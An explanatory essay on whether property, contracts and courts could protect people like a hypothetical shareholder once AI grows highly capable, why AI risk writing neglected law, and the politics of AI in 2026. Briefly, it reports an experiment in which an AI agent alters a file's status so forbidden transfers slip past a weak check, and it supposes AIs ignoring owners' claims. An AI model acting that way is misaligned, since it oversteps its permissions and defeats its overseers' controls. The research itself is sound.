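# Law and property rights in long-term planning for AI safety and governance

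## The legal ideas the debate uses

Most writing on the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) deals with what future AI systems will be able to do and what goals they will have, and little of it discusses law. The writers who do discuss law ask whether property, contracts and courts could still protect people once AI systems are far more capable than the people who run the courts, and whether legal rules could help make such systems safe. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists use different vocabularies for these questions, so the terms need some care.

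Suppose that Ruth, a nurse, paid $830 for ten shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, when it first sold stock to the public in November 2026 at $83 a share. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for ordinary investors. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading. If AI systems later outdo people at nearly everything, including the work of the judges, brokers and police officers who uphold Ruth's claim to her shares, what will keep the shares hers?

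### What a share gives its owner

A property right is a claim, recognised by other people and enforced by some authority, to use a thing, exclude others from it and transfer it. As a simple example, if Ruth owns a bicycle, she may ride it, sell it or refuse to lend it, and she can go to the police if someone takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives title to a physical thing much the same contents, plus a power to license others, as when a homeowner invites in guests who would otherwise be trespassing.

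Whether shares count as property depends on the definition. A narrow definition covers only things that someone can physically possess, which excludes shares, bank balances and patents. A broader one covers any right that can pass to another person. One test is whether the right would go to your creditors if you went bankrupt, as Ruth's shares would. Arguments about AI need the broader definition because much of the wealth they concern consists of stakes in companies.

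People can also own part of a company without controlling it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each share of the class on sale carries one vote. But a trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors, and one special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so Ruth and all the other public shareholders together could not outvote them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely and expects it to pay no dividends. Ruth's stake is therefore useful to her mostly because she can sell it, and its value to her depends on other people accepting that it is hers to sell.

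### A claim, a record and an enforcer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates private ownership with a steel factory. Jennifer owns it and may close it, even if the closure does grave harm to the town. If her employees occupy the plant to keep it running, she calls the police, who evict them at public expense. She needs no strength of her own. Her right rests on a claim that others recognise, a record that ties the factory to her, and an enforcer who will act on them. (The record is only implicit in the story, but the police would presumably want to see something.)

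Ruth's claim comes from Delaware company law and Anthropic's own charter. The record of her ownership depends on how she holds her shares. The SEC, the US market regulator, explains in *Street Name* that when an American buys shares through a broker, the broker usually holds them in its own name or a nominee's and records the buyer as the real or "beneficial" owner. The SEC notes elsewhere that investors can also register shares in their own names, on paper or on the company's books. If Ruth took the usual route, her name is on her broker's books, while the company's list very likely has Cede & Co., the nominee of a central depository. A court and the officers who carry out its orders ultimately enforce her claim.

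Each of these can fail while the others work. The record failed in a lawsuit over the buyout of the food company Dole. In December 2015 the parties settled for $2.74 a share, plus interest, payable to the former outside shareholders. According to an opinion from the Delaware Courts, those shareholders had held 36,793,758 shares, but people submitted claims, valid on their face, for 49,164,415. The National Law Review's *In re Dole Food Company, Inc., Stockholders Litigation* attributes the surplus of some 12.4 million to short selling and heavy trading. A short seller borrows shares from one investor and sells them to another, betting that the price will fall, so the lender and the buyer may both believe they own the same share. Nobody doubted that Dole's shareholders had a right to the money, and a court could order payment, but it was hard to work out who the shareholders were.

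An enforcer can fail even when the claim and the record are in order. If the police never come to help Jennifer, the employees run the factory, although the deed is still in her name and the whole town may agree that she owns it.

Claims can also fail, and sometimes they should. Until 1865, American slaveholders held people as property, with bills of sale as proof and courts to enforce their claims. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution abolished those claims, which made the bills of sale worthless even though they were still accurate records.

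An AI could upset Ruth's ownership at any of these points. If it altered the depository's ledger, it would damage the record, which backups might restore. If it persuaded a legislature to cancel old shareholdings, her claim would end legally, and backups could not restore it. An AI that the police could not stop might leave the claim and record intact but ignore them. Taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment is usually called expropriation. When someone predicts expropriation, it helps to ask which part of the right they expect to fail.

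### Contract, tort, personhood and the rule of law

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. If a roofer takes a deposit and never turns up, the customer can sue for the money. Ruth's investment also depends on contracts. Because a nominee holds the shares, she strictly has a set of rights against her broker, which has rights against the depository, and so on up the chain.

A tort is a wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue. A careless driver who knocks Ruth off her bicycle owes her for the damage to the bicycle and for her broken wrist, even though they had no contract. Lawyers group torts with contracts and property under private law, and "private law rights" are the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs.

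Only a legal person can hold such rights, but a legal person need not be human. Legal personhood is the status of an entity that can itself hold legal rights or duties. Ruth's supermarket has this status, so the company can own its shelves and employ its cashiers, and Ruth would sue the company if she slipped on a wet floor. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat the status as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. Courts can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused, a practice maritime lawyers adopted because owners were often abroad and hard to reach. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly to recognize it as an ancestor of the local Māori people. Neither step required anyone to believe that the ship or the river was conscious. AI systems do not currently have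 legal personhood (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*).

The rule of law is an ideal for how a legal system operates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), it demands that those in power act within public, settled rules, that citizens obey the law even when they disagree with it, and that ordinary people can use the courts. If Ruth gets a parking fine, she can look up the rule and appeal to someone who does not answer to the mayor, and the mayor can be fined under the same rule.

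Whether the rule of law includes respect for private property is much more disputed. John Locke, in the seventeenth century, held that even the supreme power may not take a man's property without his consent. Other philosophers confine the rule of law to the form of legal rules and the procedures for applying them. On their account, a parliament could tax away most of Ruth's gains without violating the rule of law, as long as it used a clear and general statute announced in advance. So a promise that the rule of law will survive the arrival of very capable AI is weaker than it may seem to a shareholder.

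### Terms from AI research

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and stay within the limits that people intend. If Ruth asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest flight and it pays with a stolen voucher, it has achieved the goal but broken a limit. Kolt and colleagues divide the problem into deciding how a system should act and getting it to act that way.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it affects, even if it is not hostile to anyone. A trading system that makes money by misleading small investors is misaligned with Ruth, one of those investors, even if its owner is happy with it. So when someone calls an AI aligned, it is fair to ask whom it is aligned with.

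Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically valuable work and can pursue long-term plans. The ability to plan matters particularly for law, because a ten-year contract is of little use with a party that doesn't plan ahead.

A superintelligence would be far more capable at nearly all tasks than any human or human organisation, including courts, police forces and armies. An AGI might only be a better lawyer than Ruth can afford, but a superintelligence would also outclass all the institutions she would appeal to.

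A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence too quick for society to adjust. The mechanism people usually have in mind is AI doing the research that improves AI, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a business plan built on that. Legislatures and courts would have time to amend the rules as problems appeared in a slow rise, but in a fast one Ruth would have to rely on whatever rules were in force when it began.

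AI companies have told their investors some of this directly. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI once warned investors in a subsidiary that it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. OpenAI gave that warning under an earlier corporate structure. Under the later one, described in OpenAI's *Our structure*, a foundation appoints the operating company's board.

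### Three roles for law

People who argue about whether law matters for AI risk often have different uses of law in mind, which causes much of their apparent disagreement.

One use of law is to regulate the companies that build AI. The legal duties then fall on a human organisation, which has money to lose and directors whom a court can summon. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and much of the European Union's AI Act work this way. Kolt and colleagues also include tort law here, since a company that expects to pay for the harm its product does has a reason to take care. The securities law that required Anthropic to describe its risks to Ruth before selling her anything also puts duties on the company, and it is decades older than the three AI statutes.

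Law can also serve as a standard that developers build AI systems to follow, an approach researchers call legal alignment. For example, a legally aligned system writing advertisements would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not the fraud statute applies to software. Its training and design would lead the system to follow the law, as the threat of punishment does, at least in part, with people.

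Law can also serve as a framework for dealings between humans and AIs. Both sides would rely on common rules about who owns what, which agreements hold and what happens after an injury. Some proposals would give AIs rights under those rules, but a framework could also leave the rights with humans and place only duties on AIs. Leibo and colleagues sketch something close to this duties-only arrangement for an AI that has outlived its owner. If the AI did harm, a court could seize its operating funds, much as it would seize a ship. Ruth's question about her shares mainly concerns this role of law, since she is asking whether AIs would treat the shares as hers.

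An objection to one use of law may not apply to the others. The objection that no court could punish a superintelligence is a serious problem for the framework, but it does little to weaken the case for a rule that stops a company from building the system, because the court would then be dealing with the company. The complaint that regulators move too slowly has no direct bearing on how a developer trains a model this year. A person can also want AI systems to obey the law without wanting them to own anything. Kolt and colleagues say explicitly that legal alignment does not imply rights for AIs. The uses do sometimes support each other. For instance, regulation could give outside researchers the access they need to test whether a system follows the law.

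### The main positions

Some writers argue that sharing a legal system with AIs matters more for humans than making AIs share human values. Others would give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that AIs gain more from dealing peacefully with humans than from attacking them. Supporters of legal alignment want developers to build AI systems that obey the law. Sceptics reply that legal rights will not protect humans from AIs that can overpower or outwit whoever enforces those rights. Others want governments and companies to decide in advance who will own the wealth that AI creates.

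## How little AI risk writing has used law, and why

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an essay on how people could leave competition to their AI systems and take their time deciding what they wanted. A reader commented on the forum post that people in the whole discussion hardly ever mentioned rights, especially property rights, which the reader considered the most basic kind. The reader asked whether anyone knew of a good reason for this.

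The commenter's main example was dogs at a barbecue. A weak visiting dog usually leaves the host dog's bed and food bowl alone, which is polite and also safe, while a big, strong one may take both. Even an old or small host dog sometimes refuses to back down, and the two fight. The commenter took this as a sign that something like property exists in nature, before anyone writes a law.

The host dog has a claim that polite visitors respect, but it lacks a full property right because no one will enforce that claim against a visitor who ignores it. The example therefore illustrates the problem better than any solution, since the worry about very capable AI is that it will be stronger than anyone who might try to enforce a claim against it.

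The commenter also worried that the framing might not make anyone better at discussing AI. People who have never watched dogs quarrel over a bed might not be convinced, and discussions of property soon turn to when taxation is just and when it is theft. The worry was probably in part a fear of politics, but there are several more ordinary reasons why AI risk writing has used law so little.

The complaint is also too broad, because other people in the same discussion did mention property. Christiano, in a reply, pictured a future with secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone. Binding agreements to divide up outer space also came up, and the commenter noted that the economist Robin Hanson was already hoping for law-abiding robots in 2009. But nobody in the thread said much about how the rights would stay secure, such as who would hear a dispute over a share of space or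 what would happen to someone who took more than their share.

### Looking for a count

Testing the complaint properly would require counting how much of a large sample of writing on AI risk deals with property, contracts or courts. Nobody seems to have published such a count, or a count of law review articles on catastrophic risk from AI, though a few surveys of AI research come close.

The closest measure of how much AI risk writing has used law is probably *Responsible AI* (2024), which maps research on making AI fair, accountable and safe to use. Computer science categories account for 275 of the roughly 380 articles in its core set, or 72.4%. Law is among the other subjects with at least five articles each, so its share is small. Responsible AI is also a much broader subject than long-term risk, and an article on a hospital's liability for a faulty diagnosis would get the same subject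 label as one on whether an AI could sue.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) is far broader, covering 69,290 papers accepted by ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorting the safety papers by subdomain. But 76.5% of the papers came from machine learning conferences and only 2.5% from conferences on ethics and society. None of the ten venues is a law review, so the sample excludes articles published where law professors usually publish. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) ranks the words in safety abstracts by a score that favours words common in some papers and rare in the rest. This ranking shows the field's main themes, but not the share of papers that deal with each one.

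The evidence that AI risk writing has neglected law is therefore mostly what researchers say about their own fields. Kolt and colleagues write in their survey that alignment research has generally overlooked law. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, says in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* that it turned to AI partly because of a "clear gap in rigorous legal research". Both statements come from people setting out to fill the gap, and people who start a field nearly always say that there was one. The survey is stronger evidence because its seventeen authors include technical AI researchers, who would presumably know if their colleagues had been drawing on law.

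### Most of the legal writing concerns companies

The complaint that AI risk writing makes little use of law is out of date for writing about regulation. Kolt and colleagues cite ten works, the earliest from 2019, as examples of scholarship on the people and organisations that build and use AI. Some legal scholars propose reforming tort law to address catastrophes, and lawyers can now debate the AI statutes in California, New York and the EU.

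The survey cites fewer examples of work on using law to design AI systems themselves, and most of them are newer. Of the six, two are from 2016, one is from 2022 and three are from 2025 or 2026. These are selected examples, so they don't show how much work exists, but their dates are consistent with a late start.

Law as a framework between humans and AIs seems to have had the least attention. The most developed treatment is "AI Rights for Human Safety" (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*), which proposes letting AIs make contracts, hold property and bring lawsuits. The literature on regulation does not address this use of law. A statute can require Anthropic to test its models and report the results without establishing where Ruth, the nurse with ten Anthropic shares, could take her case if an AI that no longer answered to Anthropic refused to accept that the shares were hers.

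### Why law stayed at the margin

Nobody seems to have asked AI risk writers why they left law out. Apart from those about politics, the proposed explanations each combine a fairly well documented fact, such as a belief people hold or the departments they come from, with a guess, usually less well supported, that this fact caused the neglect.

One possible reason is that people expect a single AI system to pull far ahead of everyone else and end up running everything. Such a system would have nobody to make law with. A contract is useful between parties who could each let the other down, so a system that nobody could hurt or refuse would have little use for one. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar point about money. Prices carry information between parties who trade, so money should survive unless one AI does all the economic planning. The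 essay also describes two standard answers to mass unemployment caused by AI. One is that governments will pay everyone a basic income, and the other is that an aligned superintelligence will arrive quickly and produce so much that everything becomes possible. A reader who expects the superintelligence has little reason to ask who owns what, although the essay replies that even abundance will be finite.

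So the link between a single planner and the end of money has been made in print. It is plausible, but conjecture, that early writers skipped law because they had a single AI in mind. That wouldn't have been a very good reason, because billions of people would still have disputes under a single dominant AI, and somebody or something would have to settle them.

Another guess is that AI risk writers regard law as secondary to values or power, and plenty of people do hold this view. Some forum commenters argue that if developers knew how to make an AGI respect property, they could equally make it obey laws against killing or laws that give poor people public assistance. On that view, the hard part is getting an AI to obey anything, and property needs no special attention. Others expect AIs with votes to outnumber humans and legislate human wealth away. A reader commenting on Hanson's blog post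 *Chalmers Reply #2* called property a social and political convention and doubted that it could survive the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow. The reader explained that under the present convention, whoever inhabits a body owns it and cannot transfer it. That rule developed for bodies made from food and air, and it's unclear what it would mean for a mind that runs on electronics.

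These beliefs are a weaker explanation than they seem for why AI risk writing has said so little about law. Someone who thinks AIs will ignore property law has a reason to say so, as the people above did while discussing property.

Researchers' training probably explains more. One sign is the computer science majority in *Responsible AI*. Another is the trend reported in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025), which draws on 101,919 papers from 2014 to 2024 and classifies researchers by the fields of their earlier publications. But it puts all the social sciences and humanities into one group, so a lawyer would presumably count the same as a historian, and it leaves out the specialist journals where lawyers mostly publish.

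Researchers also tend to work with others in their own field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the connections between authors in AI safety and AI ethics. Two safety authors were within five links of each other 23.6% of the time, compared with 16.9% for a safety author and an ethics author. The separation is modest, and at seven links it was no longer statistically significant. The study has no category for law, so it doesn't show how closely legal scholars are connected to either field. Anecdotally, the host of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, wrote in the notes to *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) that Salib explained how law reviews work "in the face of my incredulity".

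Some versions of this explanation also include philosophers, but with less support. Philosophers were arguing about property long before Locke, and Goldstein, who co-wrote the *Virginia Law Review* article, is a philosopher.

Law is also slow, and its reach is limited by borders. Kolt and colleagues note that an AI system might have to follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. It is unsettled whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) examines five existing AI governance frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and argues that some of their provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed human on whose behalf the AI acts. These assumptions fit badly with OpenClaw, software that lets people run their own AI agents. Ruan cites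 a count of more than 135,000 copies open to the public internet, in 82 countries.

The difficulty is real, but the claim that it discouraged writers from using law is a guess. It could as easily have encouraged them, because the prospect of a fast takeoff is a reason to start the legal work early. Ruan makes much the same argument about agents, that institutions are easiest to design before habits become fixed.

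Lawyers have also neglected AI risk. Michele Neitz, a visiting law professor at the University of San Francisco, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Michele Neitz* that many attorneys have little sense of AI's capacity for large-scale harm, because the legal industry has mostly thought about using AI for research and writing. This worries her partly because so many government officials are attorneys. If she is right, AI researchers looking for legal scholarship on extreme risk would have found little to cite. Her account agrees with the Institute for Law & AI's, but both come from people who want more lawyers to work on the subject, and neither includes numbers.

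Economists study property, so they might have filled the gap. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a February 2026 essay, Jan Kulveit complains that economists who model the world after AGI let the parameters change but assume that the structure, which presumably includes secure ownership, stays much the same. An economist who commented on the essay agreed and blamed the journals, saying that publishing on transformative AI is "a nightmare" because reviewers hate unfamiliar setups and editors prefer to avoid risks.

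In a comment on another essay, *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI*, an economics professor describes colleagues who assume AI will always be a tool that people use. On that assumption, whoever owns the machine owns what it makes, and there is no need to ask whether the machine will cooperate. But both comments promote the same "hardware-software" framework for economics, so they very likely come from one person. The habit is plausible, but the evidence for it here is one essay and one economist.

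The two best-supported explanations are that most people who worried about extreme risks from AI were not trained as lawyers, and that few lawyers shared the worry. These are nearly the same explanation, and they would also explain why legal writing on the subject grew once some lawyers joined in. However, AI became far more prominent over the same years, which would have attracted lawyers anyway.

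### The lawyers arrive

The idea for the Institute for Law & AI came out of an effective altruism student group at Harvard Law School around 2018, according to EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The organisation started in 2020 as the Legal Priorities Project, and its remit covered future generations and threats to human survival. It studied pandemic preparedness and institutional design before deciding to work only on AI, and it had taken its present name by August 2024. It now runs research fellowships for students and established scholars.

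In August 2023, more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Afterwards, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argued for "AI safety law" as a field of scholarship, proposed initial research questions and invited other scholars to get in touch. Scholars still had to argue for the field's existence in 2023, which is some evidence that earlier writing on AI risk had neglected law.

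There is now also a Center for Law and AI Risk, and Salib is its executive co-director. He advises the Center for AI Safety and is a visiting fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, where Cullen O'Keefe, a core contributor to Kolt's survey, also works. Because these organisations share people, a list of them may make the field look larger than it is.

Some researchers outside law have begun to treat AI safety as a problem of designing institutions. Ruan takes a checklist from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, manage conflict among its members and pass on its values. Dividing each of these four functions into four gives sixteen kinds of institution, including one for courts, and dividing again gives 64 items. Ruan found at most 19% of these items around OpenClaw, or between 17% and 30% under other assumptions, and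 no working coordination between the sixteen kinds of institution. The score depends heavily on whether Parsons was right about what a society needs. Ruan concedes that the theory assumes societies tend to hold together, which is doubtful where some agents try to deceive others. Ruan therefore treats the checklist as a specification for what to build, not as a forecast.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) works on a much smaller scale, though it traces its approach to the institutional economics of Douglass North and Elinor Ostrom. In its trials, an AI agent working for one organisation holds a confidential file that it may not pass to a second organisation without approval, even though a specialist there would do a better job. The "institution" consists of the rule the agent reads, the record of who may do what, and the software that can block a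 transfer. In 96 trials the agent could alter the file so that the restriction seemed to disappear. Software that relied on the file's current status let 22 forbidden transfers through, while software that checked the original permission let none through. A lawyer would recognise this as a problem of bad title records, although the setup has no court and no human owner who could bring a claim.

Neither paper addresses whether AIs would respect human property. Guive Assadi does so in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), arguing that AIs that own property would come to depend on the system that protects everyone else's.

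## The fear that law and property make AI risk political

The forum commenter's worry about raising property rights can support a serious argument for avoiding the subject. Raising it could politicise AI risk, meaning that opinions about the risk would come to follow party or ideological lines.

### The case for leaving property out

Suppose an AI safety group proposes a law under which all shares held when superintelligence arrives stay valid afterwards. Ruth, who owns ten Anthropic shares, keeps them. The company's founders keep far more, and her neighbour, who owns no shares, gets nothing. If the group instead proposes giving every citizen an equal stake in AI companies, the neighbour gains and the founders lose. People can easily see who would benefit from each proposal, and left and right have argued for centuries about whether such results are fair.

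A proposal to keep AI under human control has no obvious losers. About eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). A group that wants safety laws needs that agreement to last, because a law may take years to pass and must then survive the next change of government. If Republicans came to associate AI safety with redistribution, or Democrats with protecting shareholders, the group might never win them back. Those who want to leave property rights out of the safety debate for now can also argue that the choice of ownership rules can wait, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI follow any rule reliably.

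The case for restraint holds even if property is important, as long as talking about it now loses more support than the discussion is worth.

AI researchers have already had a fight like this. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest training runs for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but many people working on AI policy criticised it bitterly. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an emerging conflict of identity between people worried about AI's existing social harms, such as discrimination, and people worried about AI that escapes human control. The paper omits some of its references and the names of everyone who helped with it because the subject was so sensitive.

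They warned about sorting, in which people's views on separate questions bunch into two opposed groups. Sorting leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who can make one group's ideas credible to the other. For example, a Republican senator who wants AI regulation may help the cause more than another Democrat would. However, the letter called for a pause in training, so people formed camps over a proposal that did not involve property.

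### What "Politics is the Mind-Killer" advised

Some of the reluctance to discuss politics goes back to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning where people discussed AI risk early on, and to *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). Yudkowsky argued that once people pick a political side, they defend every argument for it and attack every argument against it. He therefore advised writers making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics.

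Yudkowsky's example came from AI. Researchers studying how to reason with conflicting general rules had a standard problem about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If all Quakers are pacifists and no Republicans are, is Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky thought the example distracted students from the logic and might make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

Yudkowsky's advice is about choosing examples. He called politics an important domain and wrote that he was not telling people to be apolitical. For an inherently political point, he suggested using a distant case such as Louis XVI and the French Revolution. He said a writer whose topic was an attempt to ban evolution from schools should discuss it, but without blaming the whole Republican Party. An article about who will own the wealth from AI is inherently political, so his advice would allow it, perhaps with examples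 from the enclosure of English common land, as long as it avoided insults.

Many readers remembered the title but not the rest. According to *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021), some people took the slogan to mean that politics was bad, and LessWrong ended up with a vague norm against it. The moderators allowed political posts but kept them off the front page. During the Covid pandemic they made an exception for weekly updates by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, which they admitted broke the guidelines, because they thought readers needed the information. One user objected to a rule with exceptions for favoured writers, and remarked in passing that AI safety is political too.

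Other users had been arguing about the norm for years. In the thread *“Politics is the mind-killer” is the mind-killer* (2012), one person hoped that a separate page for politics would keep it out of other discussions. Another replied that people would label each other by party there and carry the labels everywhere else. *Politics is hard mode* (2014) proposed its own title as a better slogan, partly because a taboo on politics might stop women from describing how others had attacked them or made them feel unsafe.

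A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called the slogan perhaps the rationalist idea that had aged worst, and described the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalists as techno-optimistic libertarians who expected governments to be incompetent and do nothing. When another user asked what influence such a measured essay could have had, the commenter cited social experience and intuition. A third participant shared the libertarian background but had concluded from it that governments would regulate any frightening new technology by default.

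Even if the description is fair, it does little to explain a silence about property. Libertarians distrust governments but generally like property rights and contracts, so we would expect a libertarian community to have written more about them than other people did. A libertarian leaning better explains why some early writers expected so little from regulators.

### Coase against the regulators

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase published an argument about harms between neighbours that people now apply to AI. Suppose a bakery's ovens overheat the flat upstairs, and insulation would cost less than the tenant would pay to avoid the heat. The bakery will pay for the insulation if the tenant has a right to a cool flat, and the tenant will pay for it if the bakery has a right to run its ovens as it likes. As long as the two can bargain easily, the insulation goes in either way, but they need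 to know who holds the right before they can bargain.

In his August 2026 essay *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards*, Wernick uses this argument against AI regulators. He complains that some people want to confine AI to a few licensed companies and others want to spread it widely, but neither camp asks what rights everyone else will have against whoever holds it. He rejects licensing because, following the economist George Stigler, he expects the largest companies to take over any agency that regulates them and use its rules to shut out smaller rivals.

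Wernick would give people legal title to their personal data, so companies would have to buy it. He would end the doctrine that Americans lose constitutional protection for records they hand to an intermediary, which now include their conversations with chatbots. He would also abolish Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post. Courts would then set damages for harms case by case. He answers the objection that millions of people cannot each bargain with every company by saying that organisations could do it for them, as collecting societies do for copyright holders.

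This might work for data, but it would help less with a catastrophe. A company could not pay for damage far larger than its assets, and a lawsuit after a disaster comes too late for the people who died.

Parts of the essay would please the left, though many supporters of regulation will probably take it for an old argument for small government. Wernick says the largest industry in history took its main input from the public for nothing, and ScheerPost, which published the essay, attaches a note attacking the billionaires who own the press. Wernick also quotes Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, in support of people controlling their own data. But Berners-Lee thinks people should not be able to sell it, which rules out the market Wernick wants. Both men want stronger rights for ordinary users but disagree about whether those rights should be property rights.

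An opponent can also see property claims as a defence of whoever is already rich. Investors and companies own the chips, models and data centres today, so a promise to respect property keeps them in place however unequal the result. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to US AI politics, describes a group Gage calls the AI Populists, who think the problem is who controls AI and not the technology. Someone with that view could easily take "secure property rights" to mean secure control for the present owners.

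Coase's argument shows why better wording will not remove this dispute. The insulation is installed under either rule, but the rule determines whether the baker or the tenant pays for it. The case for restraint is right that a rule of ownership benefits some people at the expense of others.

### How far AI has divided the parties

Avoiding law and property to keep AI risk nonpartisan makes sense only if AI risk is not already a party issue. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduces results from a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more concerned group since 2021.

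Three polls from 2026 also compare the parties. Between May 29 and June 1, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI. *Trump and AI* (2026) covers 1,007 likely voters surveyed on September 15 and 16. Ortutay and Sanders report an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| *Trump and AI* | Safety is the top priority for AI | 80% | 73% |
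| *Trump and AI* | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% |
| Ortutay and Sanders | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

Majorities in both parties put safety first, but they disagree sharply about the president. The partisan gap on the pace of AI seems to have grown from 5 points to about 25 over the summer, but the two pollsters used different samples and probably different wording, so this is not a reliable trend. If the gap did widen, President Trump is a more likely cause than anything AI safety researchers wrote about property. Voters often follow their party's leader, and *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described Trump in mid-September as wholly committed to AI and uninterested in its risks.

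Competition with China also divides people. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they split over whether to slow AI development if that meant falling behind China, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll found that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle it (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports found a significant advantage for Democrats (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI.

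Support for regulation is also broad, though its size may depend on the wording. Rasmussen asked likely voters to choose between government regulation and letting the free market decide, and 64% chose regulation. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted later that month, 86% of adults agreed that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Mentioning the free market may have reminded some people of their political loyalties, which is roughly what one would expect from the case for restraint. But the polls covered different populations and policies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

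The US argument over releasing powerful models shows how little public agreement can achieve. In a June 2026 poll, 68% of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced models (News Radio 920, *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation*, 2026). *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported similar support in July for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test. Yet by September, Basu considered consensus on federal regulation that year almost unimaginable.

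Property rights need an enforcer, so they face the more specific problem of whether people trust it. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reported an early 2026 poll in which 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, while 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were confident in it. People's confidence probably depends partly on who is president. A plan that relies on federal officials to protect Ruth's shares from AIs may therefore gain and lose supporters at each election.

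### Money and votes in 2026

AI companies and their investors entered politics before researchers had decided whether to discuss it. By November 6, super PACs focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the year's elections, according to Gage. (A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates.) The Leading the Future network took $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman together. It wants a single federal law that overrides state rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the rival Public First network, which wants binding rules for the leading labs.

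The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who had written an AI regulation bill as a state legislator. Bores lost, and told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

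Political spending was less successful in the general election. Of the twelve competitive races with a result on November 4, the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine, according to White (2026) in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Public First tried to avoid becoming partisan by funding both parties through separate committees. According to Gage, the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost. That leaves fewer Republicans in Congress who could act as surprising validators.

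The AI Populists were more openly partisan. Gage says they want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry. All the candidates their two super PACs targeted in the general election lost, including one Democrat. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats in 2026, so most of the Republican targets might have lost anyway. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, also caution that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named other issues, such as the cost of living.

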